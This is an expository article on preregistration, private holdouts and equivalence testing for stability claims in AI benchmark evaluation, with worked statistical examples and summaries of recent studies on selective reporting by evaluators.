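# Preregistering stability claims and using private holdout sets in the evaluation of AI systems

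## What a stability claim is and how choosing after the results misleads

Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) systems test what a system can do, or how it tends to behave, by giving it tasks and scoring its responses. A company choosing a model, or a regulator reading a safety report, also needs to know whether the score would have been about the same with different wording, on a second run, or on other tasks of the same kind. A *stability claim* is a statement that a result (a score, a difference between systems, a ranking, or the rate of some behaviour) changes by no more than a stated margin when the evaluator changes one named thing.

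Outsiders have trouble checking stability claims because evaluators usually run more than they report. Someone who has tried many tasks, prompts and analyses can look at the scores and then pick the ones that agree with each other. This is called *post hoc selection*, and it can happen without bad faith. To guard against it, evaluators can preregister, recording the claim, the method and the decision rule, with a time stamp, before the results exist. They can keep a private holdout, a set of tasks that neither the system's developer nor the people designing the analysis can see. They can also repeat the test on a fresh sample of tasks, drawn or written by a stated procedure after the original result.

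### Benchmarks, scores and task families

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. A task can be an exam question or a job that takes hours. HCAST, a benchmark from the evaluation organisation METR, has 189 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) describes each task as consisting of a written instruction, a Linux environment with the necessary files, and a program that scores the outcome. One task calls for a basic web server, and another for an attack that inserts commands into a database. A benchmark score is normally the share of tasks the system completes, though evaluators also score behaviour, such as how often a model refuses a harmful request.

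NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two things a score might estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider set of similar questions, and it can differ enough from benchmark accuracy to need its own calculation. A model might keep its score on 200 questions however they are reworded and still do worse on 200 new ones of the same kind.

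HCAST's 189 tasks fall into 78 *task families*. A task family is a group of tasks that share a template, source or environment and are similar enough that results on them are not independent. A system that can set up one web server can probably set up the next, so ten such tasks provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which uses many of the HCAST tasks, gives each task in a family of size n a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 then counts as much as four unrelated tasks, a compromise between counting it 16 times and counting it once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) addresses the same problem with clustered standard errors, which account for questions that come in related groups.

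### Stable under which change?

"The result is stable" means little until the evaluator names the change. Five kinds come up most often.

| What the evaluator changes | What stays fixed | An example of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or format of the prompt | Tasks, model | Rephrasing the instructions moves accuracy by at most 3 points |
| Random seed, the number that sets the chance element in a model's output | Tasks, wording, model | A second run lands within 2 points of the first |
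| Task sample | Model, procedure for drawing tasks | Another 200 tasks from the same source give a score within 5 points |
| Task family | Model, scoring rule | Accuracy on database tasks is within 5 points of accuracy on web tasks |
| Model version | Tasks, wording | An update moves the refusal rate by at most 2 points |

A stability claim has to state both what was changed and what was measured, because stability of one kind does not imply stability of another. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports stability of at least 0.96 for OpenAI's o4-mini when the wording, format or quality of the input changed. On questions at the edge of what a model can know, many of them unanswerable, all four models in the study scored between 0.66 and 0.77. The study's measure also rewards correct answers under strong changes, so a model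 that gave the same wrong answer every time would score badly, even though its answers would be stable in the ordinary sense.

Comparing model versions brings a further difficulty, because two runs of an unchanged model also differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to estimate how large a difference to expect when the model has not changed. It also resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases, because paraphrases of one question, like tasks from one family, are not independent evidence.

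Evaluators have begun to treat this kind of steadiness as a separate goal. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to a NIST draft on evaluation practice, uses more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models to argue that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. However, it calls its findings preliminary.

### Claims about every family at once

An average score can hide a large drop in one kind of task. Suppose a benchmark has ten task families of equal size, and a change of wording cuts accuracy in one of them from 70% to 50% while the other nine stay the same. The overall score drops by only 2 points. With a margin of 5 points, the evaluator can truthfully call the average stable, but anyone who uses the system for the affected tasks will find it much less accurate than the report suggested.

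A *family-wise stability claim* is a stability claim about every task family in a named set at once. The claim is that |a − b| ≤ m in each family, where a is the system's true accuracy in that family before the change, b is its true accuracy there afterwards, and m is the margin. A shift larger than m in any one family makes the whole claim false. Nobody observes true accuracies directly, but scores are evidence about them.

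"Task family" is not a standard phrase in the evaluation literature, and it can be confusing because statisticians use "family" to mean a set of statistical tests that belong together. The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of making at least one false claim in that set, an idea John Tukey developed in 1953. An evaluator who tests a claim in ten task families runs ten tests, and those tests form a family in Tukey's sense. Keeping the error rate down across them depends on stating the claim properly. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* uses "family" differently again, for types of change to the prompt, and developers speak of model families such as Llama or Gemini.

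### The best of twenty

To see how far selection can move a result, suppose an evaluator tests twenty configurations of a system that differ in prompt wording, sampling settings or surrounding software, and that none of these differences matters. Each configuration would complete 70% of all tasks of the relevant kind, but the evaluator scores each on only 200. The number of easy tasks among them varies by chance, so the scores scatter around 70%. The typical size of this scatter is the standard error, which for a pass-or-fail score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 percentage points.

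A configuration that the evaluator picked before the run has an expected score of 70%, but the expected score of the best of the twenty is higher. If the errors are independent, the largest of twenty draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, which is 6 points here. The evaluator should therefore expect the winner to score about 76% in the run and 70% on new tasks. In roughly three out of four such evaluations, at least one of these identical configurations will reach 75%.

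Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It comes from confusing two questions that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separate in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. The first is which candidate happened to look best on the tasks at hand, and 76% is a fair report of its result there. The second is what score to expect if somebody repeats the whole search and uses the chosen configuration on new data, and the answer is 70%. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that when researchers choose among prompts, the model's parameters stay fixed, and the bias comes purely from choosing and reporting on the same labelled data.

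An evaluator who wants to claim stability may be tempted to keep only the middle scores. Suppose that wording does affect accuracy this time, and that the true accuracies of twenty wordings vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the observed scores will span about 22 points from lowest to highest. An evaluator who drops the five highest and five lowest scores, perhaps with a plausible complaint about each wording (an ambiguous phrase, a formatting slip), can report ten wordings with a spread of 7 points, and both numbers would be accurate.

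#### Why shared tasks shrink the gap

The 76% figure assumes that the configurations' chance errors are independent. In practice, evaluators nearly always give every configuration the same 200 tasks. An easy batch then raises all twenty scores together without giving any of them an advantage, so only errors that the configurations do not share can produce a false winner. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the variance of the difference between two systems' scores as the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. This variance can fall to zero when the two systems' results are perfectly correlated.

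*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made independent mistakes. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the models' errors. If the errors of twenty configurations were equally correlated, their expected best score would be just under 74%, and the gap would shrink from 6 points to a little under 4. This is only a guide to the size of the effect, because prompts for a single language model may well behave differently from image classifiers.

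Using the same 200 tasks for all twenty scores does not remove luck, however. If the tasks happen to be easy, every score will be too high, and comparing the scores will not reveal it.

#### What selection does to real leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on 14 public benchmarks. They drew random sets of tasks from each benchmark and measured how much higher the winner of each draw scored on that draw than on the full benchmark. Each draw kept all the models' results on a task together, so the estimate accounts for shared errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks with results for 173 systems in early 2026, two systems tied for the lead at 79.2%. By their estimate, that score is about 0.9 points too high. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points,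 with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

An excess of 0.9 points is far from the 6 points of the textbook case. It is still larger than many of the advances that people announce. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues also ran a more direct check: they chose the leader on a random half of the tasks and rescored it on the other half. The average gap between the halves was 2.38 points before their correction and 0.73 after it. (Halving the tasks makes the problem worse by a factor of about 1.4, so the first figure overstates the bias on a full benchmark.)

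These estimates are based on the entries on the board, so they cannot correct for entries that were never published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous responses, let a few developers test several variants in private and withdraw scores they did not want. The paper counts 27 variants that Meta tested privately in the period before releasing Llama 4. A reader who sees one score cannot tell whether it came from a single entry or was the best of 27. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

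Developers' own reports have a similar gap. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues examined recent system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, and found very little about why developers chose the benchmarks they reported or whether they had run others.

### 2,430 ways to ask one question

The twenty configurations above are a simplification. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how many an ordinary study has. Its example is a study of whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull a later estimate toward it. People who have just considered a large number, for instance, tend to guess higher.

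Vaccaro crossed every option at six points where a researcher would have to choose:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families;
- three system prompts, the standing instructions to a model (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none);
- three distances for the initial number (high, medium, low);
- three ways of presenting it (as a comparison, embedded in the question, or incidental);
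- five estimation questions;
- two rules for outliers (keep or exclude).

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. For each, she computed an anchoring index, where zero means that the initial number had no effect and positive values mean that estimates moved toward it. Studies of people typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6. Her results ran from below zero, where estimates moved away from the initial number, to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore pick a defensible set-up that shows language models anchoring as people do, or one that shows them not anchoring at all.

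A larger study is no safeguard if the researcher chooses which results to report after seeing them. Vaccaro imagines a researcher reporting consistent evidence of human-like anchoring "across three models from different families and architectures", which reads like a robustness check. But nine models make 84 possible trios, and the remaining choices make 270 settings, so these data contain 22,680 comparisons of three models in one setting. Many remain even if each model must come from a different family, and in some of them the three models will agree. A study that commits to three models in advance and reports all three is much better evidence than one that tests six and reports the three that "worked", but readers cannot tell the two apart from the write-up.

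Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor. A single specification covers one question and one model, and few researchers would publish on so little. Averaging over the five questions would probably narrow the range of results, so the full range overstates how misleading a respectable paper could be. Her point about cost is harder to dismiss. Experimenters who work with people have to recruit and pay them for every extra condition, which discourages fishing for results, whereas another condition with a language model takes seconds and costs pennies.

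### From trial registries to AI evaluation

Medical researchers faced this problem first. Drug developers gain from positive results, and Carro and colleagues recount that trials showing a drug to be ineffective or to have side effects often went unreported. Most jurisdictions now require researchers to register a trial's methods and analysis plan in advance. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and holds more than half a million entries.

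Psychology followed after 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, published the results of repeating a set of psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, compared with 36% of the replications, and the effects in the replications were about half the original size. Small samples and a preference for surprising findings also contributed to the drop, so it does not measure selective reporting alone. The results persuaded many researchers to register their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, and OSF Registries, the best-known registry in the field, now has more than 100,000 entries. Vaccaro reports that preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results. One would expect that if registration curbs selective reporting, although researchers who choose to register may also be more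 careful to begin with.

Preregistration distinguishes *confirmatory* analysis, which tests a claim the researcher fixed in advance, from *exploratory* analysis, which looks through data for claims worth testing. Machine learning has long kept a similar separation by setting aside a test set, but people breach it easily. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman and colleagues (2023) watched six doctoral students work through a prediction problem with a registration form, then asked what they would have tried if their test scores had been disappointing. Three described steps likely to make the performance estimate unreliable, such as retuning the model and going back to the test data. The sample is very small, but the students were trained, and the researchers had just explained the purpose of the exercise to them.

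Vaccaro and Carro and colleagues have since proposed registration templates for AI work, and some studies already test claims in this way. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), on what language models report about themselves, recorded thirteen predictions based on development data, the part of the data that the researchers could examine freely. Nine held exactly as written on the test data. Without the written record, readers could not have known that there were thirteen predictions.

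### What each practice guards against

If the analyst preregisters the twenty wordings, they cannot quietly drop ten of them, and readers know how many tests a result is based on. Preregistration does not address a system's earlier exposure to the tasks.

A private holdout keeps the tasks themselves secret to guard against *contamination*, in which information about the answers reaches the system by some route other than the ability under test, most often because benchmark questions ended up in its training data. PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026) that NIST has started an evaluation programme with datasets that developers cannot see. But Xu and colleagues point out that the winner's curse comes from noise in the scores, so it persists on private benchmarks. The best of twenty scores on 200 secret tasks is as inflated as the best of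 twenty on 200 public ones. A holdout also gradually stops being secret if evaluators query it repeatedly.

A fresh sample tests whether the result holds beyond the tasks that produced it. In the example of the twenty configurations, it brings the 76% back to 70%, even when no one remembers how many configurations there were. It also shows when the original batch of tasks was lucky, which a comparison on shared tasks cannot do. But the fresh sample needs a plan too, because an evaluator who draws five and reports the most favorable one is again choosing after seeing the results.

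## Stating the claim so that it can fail

A plan restrains an evaluator only if the claim in it could turn out to be false. Almost no result would refute "The model is robust to rewording", because the evaluator can decide afterwards how much change still counts as robust and which tasks to look at. A more testable claim is "Replacing prompt A with prompt B changes the share of tasks that model X completes by no more than 5 percentage points in each of these six task families." This claim is false if the share changes by more than 5 points in any one family.

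### The parts of a testable claim

The second version names a quantity (the share of tasks completed), a change (prompt A to prompt B), a set of task families and a margin. It still needs a decision rule, which fixes in advance what result will count as support.

A stability claim has to specify the scoring rule. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared successive OpenAI models on IFBench, a set of 300 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions. IFBench has a strict scorer and a loose one that allows surface formatting errors. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy fell by 3.9 points under the strict scorer and by 0.04 points under the loose one, on the same responses. An evaluator who preregistered a 2-point margin but not the scorer could have reported either a regression or a stable result.

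A stability claim should also state precisely which change it covers. "Any rephrasing" includes wordings that nobody has tried, so the evaluator should either list the wordings or describe the procedure that generates them. With five alternative wordings in each of six families, the decision rule has to cover thirty comparisons. The evaluator should also name the families. A later section explains how to draw their boundaries.

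The margin should be the largest change that would not require anyone relying on the result to act. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) suggests that medical researchers ask what is the smallest result that would alter clinical practice, and whether their field has a standard range. In drug testing, two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their levels in the body lies within 0.80 to 1.25. AI evaluation has no such convention. A company that would change supplier over a loss of 3 points should choose a margin below 3.

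When neither theory nor practice suggests a margin, *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) proposes using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect reliably. This is better than having no margin, but the write-up should state that the margin is based on the evaluator's resources rather than the users' needs.

Developers often compress a model, usually by storing its internal numbers at lower precision, and announce that the smaller version performs as well as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None set a numerical margin in advance. Ten described the difference only in words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result, such as the percentage of accuracy recovered. No source released item-by-item results for the tasks behind its claim,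 so outsiders could not test the claims against a margin themselves. The sample is too small to estimate how common these omissions are across the field, and Singh does not call any of the claims false.

The audit also shows how a loosely worded margin can change the main result. Singh's preregistered plan set a margin of 2 points, except where a claim stated its own. He first used 2 points throughout and found one evaluation that looked too small. He then reread the plan and treated each source's largest reported loss as its own margin, which raised the count to five. He later withdrew that reading because nobody had adopted those measured losses as margins, and the count went back to one.

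### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of stability

Suppose an evaluator runs both prompts on 100 tasks. Ten tasks go from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, so accuracy drops by 5 points. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired right-or-wrong results, gives p = 0.30, well above the conventional 0.05 threshold, and the evaluator writes that rewording made no significant difference. But the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from about −11 to +1 points, so the data are compatible both with no change and with a drop of more than twice the margin.

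An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption. A non-significant result may mean that the difference is small, or that the test was too small to detect it. Treating such a result as evidence of stability is a mistake, and it gives evaluators an incentive to run fewer tasks, because a smaller test makes it easier to report that nothing changed. The mistake is old and common. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that claim on a non-significant result.

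### The equivalence test, step by step

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator assumes that the change is at least as large as the margin, and calls the result stable only if the data rule that out. The standard version uses two one-sided tests (TOST). For right-or-wrong scores on the same tasks before and after a change, the procedure is as follows.

1. Fix the margin m.
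2. Run the n tasks under both conditions. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. The estimated change is d = (c − b)/n.
3. Compute the standard error, SE = √[((b + c)/n − d²)/n].
4. Assume that accuracy really fell by m. Reject this if (d + m)/SE exceeds 1.645, the cutoff for a one-sided test at 5%.
5. Assume that accuracy really rose by m. Reject this if (m − d)/SE exceeds 1.645.
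6. Claim stability only after rejecting both.

In an example with 514 tasks, 41 go from right to wrong and 36 from wrong to right. The estimated change is −1.0 points, with a standard error of 1.7. With a 5-point margin, step 4 gives 2.36 and step 5 gives 3.50, so both tests succeed. The p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two tests' p-values, here 0.009.

Evaluators can reach the same verdict by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Here the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.8, which is inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail. The overall risk of falsely claiming stability stays at 5% because accuracy cannot have both fallen and risen by the margin.

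Running the ordinary test alongside this one gives four possible outcomes, as Lakens sets out. A change can be:

- within the margin and indistinguishable from zero;
- within the margin but clearly not zero, which happens when a large sample picks up a trivial effect;
- clearly not zero, without evidence that it is within the margin;
- undetermined, with neither test succeeding.

The last outcome is the most common in public results on compressed models. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on one task set. At a 2-point margin, 121 passed the equivalence test and 390 showed a detectable difference. About 71% did neither, so they were inconclusive.

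### How many tasks the test needs

Power is the chance that the test succeeds when the claim is true. If the true change is zero, the number of tasks required for 80% power is approximately

n = p(1.645 + 1.282)²/m²

where p is the share of tasks that change outcome in either direction. This is the paired form of the formula in Lakens. The 1.282 allows each one-sided test a 10% chance of failing, which adds up to 20%. If 15% of tasks change outcome, equally in both directions, a 5-point margin requires 0.15 × 8.56/0.0025, or about 514 tasks.

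| Margin | Share of tasks that change outcome | Tasks for one family | Tasks in each of six families that must all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5% | 172 | 280 |
| 5 points | 15% | 514 | 838 |
| 2 points | 5% | 1,071 | 1,745 |
| 2 points | 15% | 3,212 | 5,235 |

Halving the margin quadruples the cost. The difficulty of the tasks does not enter the formula except through p, and p can run against intuition. In Singh's data on compressed models, the median share was 14.0% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 4.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that is harder by most accounts. MMLU therefore needs about three times as many questions. An evaluator can estimate p on the development tasks before fixing the sample size. (Part of it may be the system's own randomness or noise in the measuring setup, the subject of the next section.)

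Singh's published tables give smaller sample sizes because his formula uses 0.842 where the one above uses 1.282. With 0.842, each of the two tests has a 20% chance of failing when the true change is zero, so the power is about 60%, not the stated 80%. In the example, his formula would give 371 tasks instead of 514. Multiplying his figures by 1.39 corrects them. He also used this formula to find that 10 of the 11 claims he could assess came from large enough evaluations, so that count is probably too high.

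All these figures assume that the true change is zero. If accuracy really drops by 2 points, the claim of stability within 5 points is still true, but the drop is only 3 points short of the margin, so the evaluator needs about 1,030 tasks. If the margin is barely larger than the expected change, supporting the claim therefore takes a very large number of tasks.

### Three claims about a set of families

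An evaluator with results from several families could make at least three different claims about them, and each has its own test.

#### "Stable in every listed family"

The family-wise stability claim is that no family changes by more than the margin. The evaluator runs an equivalence test in each of the six families at the 5% level and makes the claim only if every test succeeds. No correction for multiple tests is necessary. If the claim is false, at least one family changes by more than the margin, and that family's test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly succeeding. All six tests can succeed only if that one does, so the chance of making a false claim is at most 5%.

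Requiring all six families to pass reduces the overall power. With 514 tasks in each of six truly stable families, each test succeeds 80% of the time, but all six succeed together only 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time if the results are independent. An 80% chance of passing all six requires 96.3% power in each family, which takes about 840 tasks per family, or roughly 5,000 in total. An evaluator who plans for 514 per family is likely to reject a true claim, and will then feel some pressure to find a reason for leaving out the family that failed.

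#### "These are the stable families"

Here the evaluator tests every family and names the ones that pass. Any of them could have passed by mistake, so the relevant risk is the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive. For 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, that rate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This is the worst case, in which all 20 families change by just over the margin, but the evaluator cannot rule it out in advance.

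Holm's procedure keeps the rate at 5%. The evaluator orders the p-values from smallest to largest. With k families, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/k, the next no more than 0.05/(k − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the last. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its threshold and names only the families before it.

Suppose five families have p-values of 0.001, 0.006, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040. The thresholds are 0.010, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.050. The first three pass and the fourth fails, so the evaluator may name only the first three as stable. The fifth is excluded even though its p-value is below its threshold.

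All five p-values are below 0.05, however, so an evaluator who had planned to test "stable in every listed family" could have claimed all five. That evaluator would have taken a bigger risk, because a single p-value of 0.06 would have left them with nothing to claim, whereas Holm's procedure would still have produced a list of families to claim as stable. The plan has to specify which claim is under test. Holm's guarantee holds however the families' results are correlated, but not if the evaluator chooses the more lenient rule after seeing the p-values.

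#### "Stable in new families of this kind"

Most readers want to know about tasks that are not on the list. Adding tasks to the existing families cannot settle this, because the uncertainty comes from how much families differ.

Suppose eight families show a mean change of −1 point, with a standard deviation of 4 points between families. The 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 2.365 × 4/√8 = 3.3 points either side, where 2.365 is the t cutoff for eight observations. The average change across families of this kind therefore probably lies between −4.3 and +2.3, inside a 5-point margin. A *prediction interval*, which is meant to contain the result of one more family, extends 2.365 × 4 × √(1 + 1/8) = 10.0 points either side, from −11 to +9. So the average is stable to within the margin, but the next family's change may well fall outside it. The 90% intervals that the equivalence test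 uses extend 2.7 and 8.0 points either side and lead to the same conclusions.

Part of the 4-point spread is sampling noise. With 514 tasks in each family and 15% changing outcome, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which leaves about 3.6 for real differences between families. The calculation above includes the noise because it predicts what the next family would score in a test of the same size. Medical researchers, who use these intervals when combining trials, usually want the range of true effects, so they remove the noise first.

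*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) recommends also reporting the proportion of comparable studies in which one should expect a relevant benefit or harm. Here, if we take the mean of −1 and the standard deviation of 4 at face value and assume a bell curve, scores would change by more than 5 points in either direction for about 23% of new families. A buyer may find that percentage easier to use than an interval from −11 to +9.

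Eight families are few for estimating a prediction interval. *Response to commentary on “pembrolizumab in gestational trophoblastic neoplasia”*, a letter about a cancer drug, cites earlier statistical work warning that prediction intervals are often poorly estimated from fewer than ten studies. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* urges caution even when a method's intervals contain the new result about as often as they should on average. The calculation also treats the eight families as draws from the population that will supply the ninth. No formula can correct the bias if the evaluator picked them because they were easy to score.

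### How much families differ

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that stability depends heavily on the task. It tested nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. It presented each example in 24 ways, varying the wording, added noise, demonstrations and sampling temperature, and counted a model as robust on an example only if all 24 answers agreed. Across model-dataset pairs, average accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

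Some of this agreement is built into the measure, since a model that is nearly always right will usually give the same answer. The researchers therefore calculated how often all 24 answers would agree if each were independently right at the model's average rate. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, the models were 95% to 97% accurate. Agreement would have been 33% to 54% by chance, but it was 81% to 94% because most reviews were easy for the models however they were presented.

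Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately, because it will improve along with performance. But in their own data, two open models from OpenAI differed by 1 point in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while the larger gave consistent answers on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%. The study also covered only open models and classification tasks. A safer reading is that good behaviour on an easy family of tasks is weak evidence of good behaviour on a hard one, which is a reason to make and test claims separately for each family. An evaluator can also raise an average across families by adding easy tasks.

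### Changes that cancel inside a family

Averages can also hide changes within a single family. If 8% of tasks go from right to wrong and another 8% go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but anyone who relied on the first 8% now gets wrong answers.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless invented words in front of benchmark questions and measured how this changed each model's chance of answering each question correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy stayed the same to one decimal place. But its chance of answering a given question correctly moved up or down by an average of 4.3 points more than random variation would produce. In the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on average. On GPQA, Mistral Large 3 lost 3.0 points overall and 53.2 points in its worst-affected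 tenth.

Selecting the worst tenth post hoc would show a drop even if the added words did nothing. The researchers estimated that spurious drop by resampling runs without the added words, and subtracted it. They say this corrects for the average noise but does not give an unbiased estimate of the effect. The affected questions also differed by model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' question-by-question changes was 0.00, so an evaluator cannot find one model's fragile questions by testing another.

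Updates to a model have a similar effect. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), a preregistered study, adapted a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error. Cacioli ran 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each on an older and a newer model from each of two developers. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5. It did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, so declines offset most of the improvements.

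For the Qwen pair, the study counts a shift from 5 right answers in 10 to 7 in 10 as reliable, although two sets of ten runs at a steady 50% would differ by at least that much about half the time. Most of the changes were far larger, with a median of 9 answers in 10. Cacioli also reports that the 254 deteriorations did not exceed the chance level of 299, obtained by shuffling the version labels. But 299 is close to the upper limit expected from tossing a coin for the direction of each of the 560 changes, so this check seems to test the direction of the changes, not whether accuracy changed at all. The paper gives conflicting counts of changed questions for the other pair, Llama 3 and 3.1 (426 in one place and 591 in another), so the Qwen results are safer to use.

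Xu and Wu provide stronger evidence on recent models. They ran 900 questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference survived a correction for multiple testing. They compared three pairs of models on three benchmarks, and in all nine comparisons the success rate reliably rose on some questions and fell on others. For example, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on a set of olympiad mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, but the success rate reliably fell on 6% of the problems. When they shuffled the results between models 1,000 times, no question counted as changed in at least 95% of the shuffles. However, they chose benchmarks on which the models often gave mixed results, and rejected others, including MMLU-Pro, for having too few such questions. The proportions would probably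 be lower on a typical benchmark.

Their method can also be used to test claims about single tasks. They ran an equivalence test on each question, checking whether the 95% confidence interval for the change lay within 20 points either way. Between 54% and 80% of questions passed, depending on the comparison, and between 8% and 25% remained inconclusive even after 50 runs per model. An evaluator could preregister a limit on the share of tasks that get reliably worse, but would need repeated runs to test it. Publishing the number of tasks that flipped in each direction takes much less work, because every evaluator who runs the paired test already has those counts.

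### Rare behaviours

A margin in percentage points works badly for behaviour that ought to be very rare. If a model gives dangerous instructions in 0.5% of trials and an update raises this to 5%, the rate has increased tenfold but would still count as stable under a 5-point margin. The evaluator should instead set a ceiling on the rate, or a limit on the ratio of the new rate to the old one.

A system can have a nonzero failure rate and still show no failures in a test. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So after 300 trials without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials.

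This bound assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are ten paraphrases of each of 30 requests, and the model treats all paraphrases of a request alike, the evaluator effectively has 30 observations and an upper bound of 9.5%. Pooling families causes a related problem. Six families with 50 clean trials each support a bound of 1% for an equal mixture of them, but only 5.8% for any one family. To claim a rate below 1% in every listed family, the evaluator needs 299 clean trials in each.

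### Rankings

Whether a ranking holds depends on the smallest differences between the systems in it, and a small change in the experiment can reverse those. Singh's second study compared GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of compressing a model that use a sample of text to decide how to round its internal numbers. Singh compressed four models with each method, using five different random samples of text, and scored the results on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the choice of sample changed which method scored higher.

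Three of those reversals were on a set of 1,000 school mathematics problems, in cases where the average gap between the methods was at most a little more than one standard error. Methods that close can easily swap places. The two reversals on MMLU are harder to dismiss because the choice of text sample moved scores by many times the standard error. Averaging over all five samples made the rankings more stable. In six of the eight combinations, the average ranking stayed the same in more than 95% of resamplings. A claim about a ranking should therefore state what the evaluator averages over.

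The claim should also have a margin. "The order of these ten systems will not change" covers 45 pairs and will fail if two near-equal systems swap ranks, which few readers would care about. "No system will overtake another by more than 2 points" is easier to defend and more useful. For a single system, the evaluator can give a range of ranks by testing it against the other nine with Holm's procedure. If two are clearly better and four clearly worse, its rank is from third to sixth.

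### What a finite set of tests can certify

Every claim so far is about an average over a set of tasks, even if that set is a single family. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows mathematically why a finite test can support claims about averages but usually not a claim that a system never fails.

Random sampling is enough to estimate average performance, whatever the system is like inside. The number of trials needed to estimate it to within ε in each of m unrelated families grows in proportion to m/ε². Choosing tasks more cleverly does not avoid this in general, and the growth is no slower if only the worst family's score is needed. Fewer trials can be enough when families overlap, so that one task is informative about several of them. Wu and colleagues can then estimate the averages with on the order of (1 + V)log(m/δ)/ε² trials, where δ is the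 accepted chance of error and V measures how badly a single shared sample covers all the families. With δ at 5% and V unchanged, going from 10 families to 100 raises the number of trials by less than half, whereas testing each family separately would multiply it by at least ten.

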